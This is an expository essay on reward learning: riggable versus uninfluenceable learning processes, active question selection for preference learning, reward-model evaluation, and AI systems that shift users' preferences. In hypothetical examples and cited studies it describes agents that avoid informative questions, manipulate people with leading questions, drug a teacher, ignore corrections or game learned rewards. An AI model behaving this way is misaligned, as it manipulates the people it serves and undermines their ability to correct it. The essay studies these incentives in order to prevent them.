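*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* adds that a process that is unriggable but influenceable tends to become riggable when the agent gets more information. The child's process is unriggable only if P(BD) and P(DB) are exactly equal. Suppose the parents' answers are independent, and the child finds its mother's diary, which raises the probability that she will say "banker" from 0.5 to 0.9. P(BD) is now 0.45 and P(DB) is 0.05, so asking her is worth 3.6 more than asking the father, and the child will sacrifice up to that much reward to ask her. The definition covers every partial history, so strictly speaking, the process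 was never unriggable if the child could have found the diary. A designer who left the diary out of the model would have wrongly concluded that the process was unriggable.

The essay contrasts this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career and takes over whichever parent the child asks. The ghost's opinion is a fact about the world, so this process is uninfluenceable, and the child's observations have the same probabilities as before. If the child finds the ghost's diary, its forecasts for both parents change by the same amount, so the child still has no reason to favour either parent. A process is uninfluenceable if it stays unriggable whatever true information the agent receives.

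### Refusing to ask

An agent can also steer its estimate by avoiding evidence. Suppose the child chooses a career as well as which parent to ask. A career in banking is worth 10 by the banker function and 0 by the doctor function, while a career in medicine is worth 0 by the banker function and 1 by the doctor function. The child knows that both parents would say "doctor", but it can also choose a career without asking, which leaves its estimate split evenly between the two functions.

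If the agent asks, it becomes certain of the doctor function, goes into medicine and scores 1. If it doesn't ask, it goes into banking and scores ½ × 10 = 5. It therefore doesn't ask, even though asking carries no penalty and it already knows what the answer would be. Its banking career scores 0 under the doctor function, which both parents would have endorsed. Armstrong and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents they trained in a small gridworld.

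This looks like a violation of Good's theorem, under which free information never lowers expected reward. A graph in *Rigged reward learning* helps to show what went wrong. Like Skyrms's graph, it plots expected reward against a probability, in this case the probability q of one of the reward functions. In the child's case, q is the probability of the banker function, and the highest expected reward without further learning is the larger of 10q and 1 − q.

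If the parents were honest sources about an open question, an answer would move q from ½ to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The child's average score would be (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, compared with 5 for not asking, so the value of information would be 0.5. But if the child already knows what the answer will be, asking moves q from ½ to 0 with certainty, and the score falls from 5 to 1. This drop comes from moving along the curve and does not measure the value of information.

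Good's proof requires the estimates after an experiment to average out to the estimate before it. Unriggable processes meet this requirement. An agent with such a process and final scoring therefore never loses by hearing a free answer, as long as asking has no other effects. A riggable process gives no such assurance. (*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds a different limit to the theorem, which concerns a single decision maker. When an AI assists a person, even a perfectly aligned assistant may have reason to interfere with what the person observes, for example to communicate something only it knows.)

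The "Cake or Death" agent's refusal to ask had a different cause, which was present scoring. A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, troubled by an agent that gives someone heroin instead of asking first, proposes a similar method in which the agent acts on its current estimate and updates only after it sees the result. This doesn't help if the child foresees the effect of asking, because by its present estimate the medical career that follows from asking is worth 0.5 and the banking career that follows from not asking is worth 5.

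A rule that seems careful can be riggable too. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. Under one rule, the AI asks a guard at random and accepts the answer. Under another, it first investigates until it is 99% sure which guard is truthful, then asks that guard and accepts the answer.

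The careless rule is the proper learning process, because the AI can't steer the answer and hearing it rules out half the possibilities. The careful rule leaves room for manipulation. Suppose the AI is 98% sure that the red guard is truthful, expects this guard to say "cake", and would find death much easier to maximise. It can avoid the last bit of evidence and never ask, or take control of the guard and force the answer "death". It has plenty of time to do so, because the rule doesn't require it to accept any answer until it is 99% sure. The careless rule may still teach the AI the wrong thing, since a learning process can be hard to steer without being accurate.

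### Paying to learn and paying to steer

A learning bonus can also make an agent give up reward, but the agent gains information in return. With two pulls left, the two-arm agent gave up 0.05 of expected reward and gained 0.88 bits of information. The child who knows both parents' answers, by contrast, gives up 1 and gains no information.

The difference is clearest when the child is unsure of both answers. In the last row of the table of priors, the mother says "banker" with probability 0.7 and the father with probability 0.5, so her answer yields 0.88 bits and his yields 1 bit. A knowledge seeker would ask the father. The reward learner gives up 1 unit of reward and some information to ask the mother, because she is more likely to say "banker".

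The agent that watched the flickering display was also sure to lose task reward, but a designer could limit that loss by lowering the weight on its bonus, and the child has no bonus. The child maximises the reward it expects to be told is correct. How much reward it will give up to do so depends on how much easier one candidate reward function is to satisfy than another, and on how far the child can shift the probability of each. If banking were worth 1,000, the child would give up almost 999 to ask the mother.

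If the learning process is uninfluenceable, an agent may still give up some reward to learn about its reward function, but it can't steer the process toward a function that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues show this for an agent that treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and learns about it from user-provided data. They assume that the data don't affect the rest of the world, provide no other information about how the world works, and don't directly affect the reward. Under these assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward. In their example with rocks and diamonds, the agent goes to a trustworthy user as soon as possible and then collects what the user wants.

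This is a much better motive than the child's, but Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about their preferences.

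## Choosing questions about the reward

An agent that learns its reward from people takes up their time, and asking them questions may also delay its own work. Researchers in active reward learning study how to choose the most useful questions. An agent can choose the question whose answer it is least able to predict, the one whose answer would give it the most information about the reward function, or the one whose answer would most help it decide how to act. These criteria often lead to different questions.

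### Teaching as well as asking

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's actions. It usually assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns the problem into a game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows it, which gives the robot a reason to ask questions and the human a reason to teach.

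In their example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out thinking every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02, but the robot would then conclude that staples are better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. One item of each kind is worth only 1, but it leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore give up 0.02 to inform the robot. Making one of each is the human's best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

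The model assumes that the human knows θ and that θ never changes. Researchers now call such games assistance games, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents them as an alternative to the usual way of training AI assistants from human feedback. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version.

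### Hard questions and informative ones

Asking where the answer is least predictable can produce useless questions. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe a robot that must learn how fast a person would like it to reach for a plate, and that initially treats all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. It asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because a correct answer would rule out half the range, but few people could tell the two apart. They also proved that volume removal, a popular selection rule of this type, gives its highest possible score to a question whose options are identical.

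They recommend choosing the question with the highest expected information gain about the reward function. As with the doubtful coin, this is the entropy of the forecast minus the part due to noise, which here is the person's own indecision. A common assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers option A to option B with probability

exp(R_A) / [ exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) ],

where R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two options. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. If both rate A and B the same, the answer is a coin flip and yields nothing. If A is better by 2 under one function and worse by 2 under the other, the robot's forecast is still even, but the person picks the better option 88% of the time. The answer now yields 0.47 bits.

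*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about pairs that are nearly tied, on the grounds that they are the most ambiguous. That makes sense if the two rewards look close because the agent has learned little about them, but if the agent already knows they are close, the answer will be mostly noise.

Requests for demonstrations have the same problem. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier method that asks an expert to start wherever the expert's actions seem least predictable. They used a grid containing a jail with no exit. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert acts at random, and the method can keep requesting demonstrations there forever.

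Bıyık and colleagues also let the robot decide when to stop asking questions. It subtracts a penalty from each question's expected information gain and stops when the result is negative for every question. The designer still has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth, which is the same problem as choosing the weight of a bonus.

### Answers that change no decision

A question can be very informative about the reward without helping the agent choose what to do. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person and can make only four moves. Two routes might be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four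 foods.

In a numerical version of this example, suppose the cherry is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 1 to 8, and the pear any whole number from 1 to 4. The apple is equally likely to be worth 1 or 5, and the corn is known to be worth 2. The robot can bring the cherry and either the apple or the corn.

| Question | Information (bits) | Expected reward after the answer |
|---|---|---|
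| None | 0 | 7.5 |
| What is the cherry worth? | 3 | 7.5 |
| What is the pear worth? | 2 | 7.5 |
| What is the apple worth? | 1 | 8.0 |

Only the least informative of the three questions is worth asking, because the robot will switch to the corn if it learns that the apple is worth 1.

Lindner and colleagues considered maximising information about which policy is best. But keeping a probability for every policy is usually infeasible, and it makes little difference which policy is best if the leading ones earn nearly the same. Their method instead works as follows:

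1. The agent draws several reward functions from its beliefs and finds a good policy for each.
2. It picks the two policies whose difference in return it is most uncertain about.
3. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain about that difference.

The cherry adds the same amount to both routes, so it drops out of the difference.

In one test, a simulated swimming robot had to travel along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, the method's policy fell short of the best return by 2.4, compared with 11.8 for random questions and 13.3 for questions chosen by information gain about the reward. The method took about 40 hours to run, while the others took two or three. It also learned faster on average across eight standard movement tasks, but did worse than random questions in a few of them.

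An answer that is useless in one environment may matter in another. If someone moved a wall, for example, the robot might be able to reach the pear. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward function that carries over to new environments.

Bajgar and colleagues therefore offer two rules. The first is to seek information about the reward, which suits a researcher studying what motivates mice in a maze. The second is to seek information about where the agent's current policy makes mistakes. For the second rule, they bound the expected number of demonstrations needed before the policy's return is, with high probability, within a chosen distance of the best return. They say this is the first such guarantee that allows for imperfect experts.

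### Fewer than 20,000 choices

Developers often train language models by showing raters pairs of responses, fitting a reward model to the raters' choices, and then training the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared ways of choosing the pairs. One rule, infomax, picked the pair for which the reward model's prediction of the rater's choice was most uncertain. It did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible reward functions and pairs the best response under each. The researchers suggest that infomax sought information whether or not it helped to find good responses.

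Several of the same researchers later reported much larger savings in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They trained a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters. Their reward model has a main estimate of the reward and 100 small additional networks that each give their own. Each network combines a fixed random part with a trained part, so the networks tend to disagree where the data have taught them little. Together, the additions increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

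Training goes through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. For each pair, each of the 100 networks predicts the probability that a rater would prefer the first response.
3. The rater sees the pair for which these predictions vary most.
4. After each batch, the system updates the reward model and then the language model.

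If all the networks give each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, the variance is zero, so the rule avoids pairs that the networks agree are ties. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", and a choice between those two gives much more information.

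This is essentially the infomax rule that did worse in the 2024 study. It may have done better this time because the language model now improves during training, so the 16 responses are ones it might actually give. In the earlier study, the language model stayed fixed.

Asghari and colleagues compared their method with offline training, which collects every choice on responses from the original model before fitting the reward model and training the language model. They measured how often each trained model beat the original on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched offline training with 200,000.

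The thousandfold gain at one million choices is a projection. To get it, they fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. Extending the curves, they predict that their method with a million choices would match offline training with a billion. That is 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 in the offline comparison. For the gain to grow from tenfold at 20,000 choices to a thousandfold at a million, each doubling of their method's data would have to be worth about 4.5 times as much offline data. A small error in b would change the projection a lot.

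A reward model, based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the human choices in this experiment and also judged the win rates. Only part of the gain comes from choosing better questions. Updating both models as choices arrive also helps greatly, provided that the training signal includes a small positive constant, without which performance eventually collapses.

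### Random questions as a rival

Other recent results are less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection with a method that trains the language model directly on choices, without a separate reward model. Active selection gave negligible gains in win rate over random pairs, even though each cycle of asking and updating took about 20 times as long. It did help one small model avoid occasional collapses in general ability.

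They tested only one selection rule, on models with up to seven billion parameters. The rule chose prompts for which the model's responses were most uncertain, then pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The second step favours pairs whose outcome the model already predicts confidently, which is nearly the opposite of looking for disagreement. The result is therefore weak evidence against the method of Asghari and colleagues.

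*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that several established methods, including double Thompson sampling, produced worse preference data than random selection. These methods often paired two strong responses, but pairing a strong response with a clearly weaker one produced better training data. Double Thompson sampling had performed best in a 2024 comparison, where the learned reward model only had to pick the best of 100 responses. The best question therefore depends on how developers will use the answer.

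Designers can also save people's time by sending the pairs that the reward model is most uncertain about to a stronger language model, as in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025).

### Can an informative question manipulate?

These methods take the person's preferences as fixed, so a question can only reveal them. Armstrong and a commenter argued over this assumption in 2018 in the comments on *Reward function learning*. The commenter proposed that an AI ask whichever question has the highest value of information. An AI gains nothing by asking when it already knows the answer. A Bayesian also can't expect an answer to move its beliefs in a chosen direction, because its possible later beliefs average out to its current beliefs.

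Armstrong replied that a series of questions might end with the person agreeing to be lobotomised into a "brainless drugged pleasure maximiser". If the agreement counts as valuable information, the AI has a motive to find those questions.

Whether it counts depends on how the AI treats a "yes". Suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.1% chance that its owner wants the procedure, which is worth 1,000 if wanted and 0 if not. Ordinary help is worth 10 either way. The AI can ask a plain question, which gets a truthful answer, or leading questions, which get a "yes" from everyone who wants the procedure and from 90% of those who don't. The table shows the AI's expected score.

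| What the AI takes "yes" to be | Plain question | Leading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of what the owner already wanted | 10.99 | 10 |
| Permission, whatever the owner wanted | 10.99 | 901.1 |
| Evidence of what the owner wants now, if the questions changed it | 10.99 | 901.1 |

The first row supports the commenter. An AI that knows its questions are leading gives the "yes" little weight, so the probability rises only from 0.1% to 0.11%. The AI would give ordinary help anyway, so the leading questions are worth nothing to it, while the plain question is worth 0.99.

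The second row is Armstrong's objection that a designer may program asking as an endorsement of a plan rather than as a way to get information. The AI can then be almost sure the answer will be "yes" and still benefit from asking. The commenter's rule excludes this only if the learning process treats answers as evidence. The commenter also requires that no series of questions can shift the average estimate, which Armstrong pointed out is his own definition of an unriggable process, so the argument assumes the property that a designer would have to secure.

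In the third row, 90% of the owners who didn't want the procedure actually come to want it because of the leading questions. The AI can ask these questions and still be a perfect Bayesian. Once it has decided to ask them, it expects with 90% probability that the owner will want the procedure afterwards, and its probability after hearing the answers is still 90% on average. If it had decided to ask the plain question, that probability would have been 0.1%. Bayes' rule keeps the AI from expecting the answers to move its probability in a particular direction, but the AI can still choose which future to expect by choosing its questions, as the cooking robot did with its levers.

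Armstrong argued that when an AI asks a person about their preferences, the AI learns what the person wants, the person learns it too, and the person forms new preferences. He thought the third effect was essential, because people's preferences are messy and incomplete, but that it could also let the AI manipulate people. The commenter agreed that it was essential, but thought an AI could act on its current best guess about the person's preferences and accept later changes without predicting them. An AI that can't predict how its questions affect people won't choose questions for that effect.

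This removes the motive to manipulate, but also the protection in the first row. An AI that mistakes a leading question for a plain one becomes certain after a "yes" and carries out the procedure on an owner who probably never wanted it. The AI wouldn't look for leading questions, but it might ask one by accident.

Some evidence suggests that treating preferences as settled can do harm. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning what they liked. Assistants that accounted for this learning helped them, but an assistant that ignored it could leave them worse off than having no assistant. The simulations support modelling how people learn, though they don't test whether questions create new preferences.

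Information gain also can't be used to decide whose answer should count. *Reward function learning* describes a robot that can ask an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash, where the infant answers at random. The robot accepts the first answer it gets. Like the child with two independent parents, it can't shift its average estimate. Either person's answer settles the robot's task and so gives it one bit of information about that task, so a robot choosing by information gain has no reason to prefer the adult.

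The language-model experiments can't settle the dispute, because a simulated rater's preferences stay the same whatever the system asks. But Asghari and colleagues suggest that an AI could in future frame comparisons to get more informative choices, for instance by explaining to raters why one response is better. An explanation that helps raters judge could also change what they want.

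## Judging a reward-learning process

A high score doesn't show that an agent has learned the right reward function, since the child could raise its score just by choosing which parent to ask. To judge the learning, we need a standard that the agent's choices can't affect.

### Two parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues used such a standard when they put the child's problem on a four-by-three grid. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting point and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 per turn. As before, the first answer settles the agent's reward function, and until the agent gets one, its estimate stays evenly split between the two functions.

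The researchers stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. They compared a standard agent, which maximises its final score, with a "counterfactual" agent, which tries to act on whatever answer the mother would give. Both learned by Q-learning, in 1,000 runs for each set of beliefs about the parents. The table gives the values of the policies they learned.

| Beliefs about the answers | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
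|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same | Asks the father, obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent spends four extra turns asking a question whose answer is already known, which loses it 0.4 by both reward functions. In the second, it avoids a question because the answer could lower its own score. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer, and when the parents disagree, which happens half the time, it earns −0.3 by the mother's answer. Comparing the agents' own scores would favor the standard agent in the second and third cases, even though it does much worse there by the mother's answer.

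The results depend on the decision to trust the mother. If the father's answer were the correct one, the standard agent would score 5.2 in the third case and the counterfactual agent 2.25. The experiment illustrates what happens when an agent can choose its source, but it doesn't establish which source a designer should trust.

### Learning what it would have learned

The counterfactual agent is one case of a fix that works for any reward-learning process. Armstrong and colleagues introduce the fix with the example of a reward written on a note in an envelope. An agent that must maximise the reward someone wrote an hour ago can only find out what was written. If the agent must maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the note itself. The fix is to have the agent maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the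 agent on. The agent can still write a note, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

The general method has four steps:

1. The designer fixes a default policy d.
2. For each possible world w, the agent works out which complete histories d would produce there.
3. It applies the original learning rule to those histories and averages the results. This gives each reward function R a probability in that world: η(R | w) = Σ over h of P(h | d, w) × P(R | h).
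4. The agent then follows whatever policy it likes, and treats its real history only as evidence about which world it is in.

The probabilities η depend on the world and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

For the child who gives the worlds BB, BD, DB and DD probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, suppose the default is to ask the mother. The father's answer then no longer determines the child's career, but is evidence about what the mother would have said. The probability that she would have said "banker" rises from 0.7 to 0.8 if he says "banker" and falls to 0.6 if he says "doctor". Asking either parent now scores 7.3 on average, whereas asking the father used to score 5.5. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child now asks the father, so it no longer gives up reward to steer its own learning.

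### What the repair costs

The designer must choose the default, and doing nothing is often a bad choice. In the gridworld, an agent that does nothing asks nobody, so the original rule leaves its estimate evenly split. The repaired agent would then take the money regardless of what the parents thought. A good default gathers enough evidence to settle the question without influencing the people who provide it.

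The agent also has to predict what people would have said in circumstances that never arose. Everitt and colleagues point out that it can learn to do this only if people update the reward function in a stable, learnable way that is the same in real and imagined circumstances. The calculation can also take a lot of computation. But the counterfactual agent can learn from experience how people update the function, which is an advantage over an agent that treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact. That agent never observes the fact directly, so the designer has to specify what each kind of feedback reveals about it, and a mistake in that specification can make the agent dismiss good feedback.

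The most serious drawback is that people may lose the ability to correct the agent later. Suppose a cleaning robot's default policy is to ask its owner one question and then stand still. The real robot cleans the house and breaks a vase, and its owner tells it to keep away from the shelves. Under the default policy, the vase would have survived and the owner would have said nothing, so the robot may ignore the correction. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore work out a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

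Everitt and colleagues suggest that people could keep some control if the agent planned as though its learning process would never change. The agent would then have no reason to resist if people replaced that process. If the learning went wrong, people could switch to a process that always returns the current reward function.

Armstrong and colleagues hope for a compromise in which the process is "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify while it runs. An earlier essay, *Reward function learning the learning process*, suggests accepting a little rigging in exchange for good qualities elsewhere, and calls for research on how to measure rigging. In the child's case, a natural measure is how far the child can shift the probability of the banker function. If a designer could keep that shift below 0.01, the child would give up at most 0.09 to ask the mother.

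But the same limit would allow a sacrifice of almost 10 if banking were worth 1,000. It would also miss the chess player that inverts its reward and loses on purpose, because this player doesn't shift the average.

### Uninfluenceable and still wrong

An uninfluenceable process can also learn the wrong thing, or nothing. The same essay gives three examples: the household robot could always ask the infant, who answers at random; it could find out what the adult wants and do the opposite; or it could keep a fixed estimate forever. The robot can't steer any of these processes, so all three meet the definition.

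A later review of the 2020 paper on an online forum goes further, arguing that a process can meet the condition and still give the agent a reason to harm its human teacher. Suppose the process assigns probability 1, whatever happens, to a reward function that measures how much the teacher smiles. The agent can't influence which reward function it gets, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher.

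The reviewer's example generalises. Under final scoring, every reward-learning process gives each complete history one fixed score, R\*. A designer could replace a riggable process with one that gives R\* probability 1 from the start. The new process is uninfluenceable because it never learns anything, but the agent behaves as before, so the child still gives up reward to ask its mother. Armstrong and colleagues note that we can't tell from R\* alone whether a process is riggable. A test for steering is therefore useful only if we also judge separately whether the candidate reward functions, and the facts that select them, are the ones people care about.

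### Accuracy on people's choices

In the gridworld, the researchers could declare the mother right, but developers of language models have no such authority, so they usually test a reward model against recorded choices. A benchmark contains prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and the reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better one higher.

A reward model can be highly accurate and still lead to a disastrous result. Suppose it ranks 100 possible responses correctly, except that it puts the worst one at the top. It gets only 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, an accuracy of 98%, but a language model that maximises this reward will always give the worst response.

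Lai, Huang and colleagues (*R-Align*, 2026) found a large effect of this kind. They trained copies of the same language model with two different reward models, both of which write out their reasons before choosing. The reward models had nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on one of them), and reward rose steadily in both training runs. But one trained model kept improving on tests of science, coding and general ability, while the other's performance collapsed.

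On the benchmark just mentioned, 40% of the better reward model's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 59% for the other model. In one example, a user's presentation has gone badly, and a reward model correctly prefers a consoling reply, but because it has bullet points. A language model trained with that reward model can learn to add bullet points without becoming any more consoling.

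Across the reward models tested, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of the trained language model, while the share of pairs with both the right choice and the right reason had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. But there were only a handful of reward models, and their accuracies were very similar, which would weaken any correlation with accuracy. Another language model also wrote most of the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. The collapse is better evidence, because it happened under the same training set-up with a reward model that looked slightly more accurate on two of the three benchmarks.

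Training a reward model on choices alone can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained one model this way, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct choices with bad reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded good reasons as well, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%. A language model trained with this second reward model averaged 61.7 on their tests, compared with 59.4 for one trained with the first.

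Other work also suggests that accuracy isn't enough. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that accuracy is a good guide when a reward model only has to pick the best of several finished responses, but that it is necessary, not sufficient, for successful training. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more than benchmark scores, and a small reward model tended to make the language model's answers longer. Choosing better test pairs may help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests individual users' preferences, reports that its scores match the quality of trained models significantly more closely than those of other benchmarks.

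### Distance from a reference reward

If a trusted reward function exists, researchers can compare a learned one with it without training an agent. A measure called EPIC first removes differences due to potential-based bonuses, since these don't affect the best policy. It then finds the correlation ρ between the two rewards and calculates the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect disagreement.

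The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the EPIC distance between two reward functions puts an upper limit on how much the resulting policies can differ in performance. STARC, a later family of measures, also provides a lower limit, so a large distance shows that optimising the wrong function could do real harm. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), some versions of STARC track the worst-case loss slightly better than EPIC. But they require estimates of future reward, which can take as much computation as the policy training these measures were meant to avoid.

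The reference reward may itself be a poor measure of good behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes a reward function for a simulated robot, then revises it based on how a policy trained on it performs. On tasks for a humanoid robot, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch also scored well by the reference reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

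Only two people rated the behaviour, and both were authors on the paper. They agreed well about whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less about whether it moved naturally (0.54). Two raters are still enough to identify an obvious failure, such as a robot hopping backwards when it should be walking.

### Means mistaken for ends

A reward model can predict people's choices perfectly and still be a terrible goal for an agent. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it and eat them only as a means to better health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how a learning method that confuses means with ends can lead to misalignment.

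A model of choice proposed in 2024 assumes that people judge a short stretch of behaviour by the reward it contains plus the reward they expect to follow from where it ends. The usual learning method assumes that only the reward within the stretch counts. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting position, and the comparisons link all the positions together. With enough data, the usual method then learns how promising each position is but mistakes this for the position's reward. The mistake doesn't affect its predictions of people's choices, which are as good as any model could make.

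In a small example of the damage, an agent moves between a waiting state (reward 0), a preparation state (reward −1) and a goal state (reward 100). Each attempt to leave the waiting state has a 1 in 100 chance of success. From preparation, the agent can stay or go on to the goal, which always leads back to waiting. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step.

Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 for preparation. Under this reward, a full round earns 105, or 1.03 per step, while staying in preparation earns 5 per step. The agent therefore prepares forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between reward and expected future reward has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. If the designer instead gave the extra reward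 as a change in potential, it would cancel out over each round.

Something similar happened in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward had to climb a ladder to get a key, but climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive hand-washing that learns from professional transcripts. It might keep persuading a patient to delay washing for a minute, and never build up to a cure, because a cured patient would leave. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, so how often this happens in complex environments is still an open question.

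### When the system changes the preferences

These tests assume that the right answer stays the same while the system acts. Carroll and colleagues consider what to do when it changes. One of their objectives, which resembles the counterfactual repair, evaluates each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point if the AI had done nothing. This protects Bob from conspiracy theories, and it would also let him drop them if he had started out believing them.

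The objective does worse with Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate a poet's life. Without the AI, he would never try it, so he would keep the ambition. The objective therefore favours pushing him into poetry, and he then rates every step of his new life at −10.

A stricter objective allows the AI to influence someone only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. This is nearly the reverse of sacrificing reward with certainty. It is also very restrictive, and in Bob's case it allows the AI only to do nothing.

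*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has a model infer a person's current reward function from examples of their choices, so developers don't have to retrain the model whenever preferences change. This helps when people change their minds by themselves, but a system that changed people's preferences and then tracked the new ones would look just as accurate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this danger "preference laundering", where a system appears to serve a user's wishes while shaping them to suit its own objectives.

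Some evidence suggests that AI systems can have such influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study in which agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term. Because the agents had these incentives, the study does not show that ordinary reward learning produces such influence.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with what would have happened under a baseline policy. In education, the baseline might be a human tutor. This is more permissive than a ban on influence, and resembles an almost unriggable process. The designer again has to choose the baseline, and the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is good. A statistics course might shift a student's preferences further than a month of gambling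 adverts, so a limit on size alone could forbid the course and allow the adverts.
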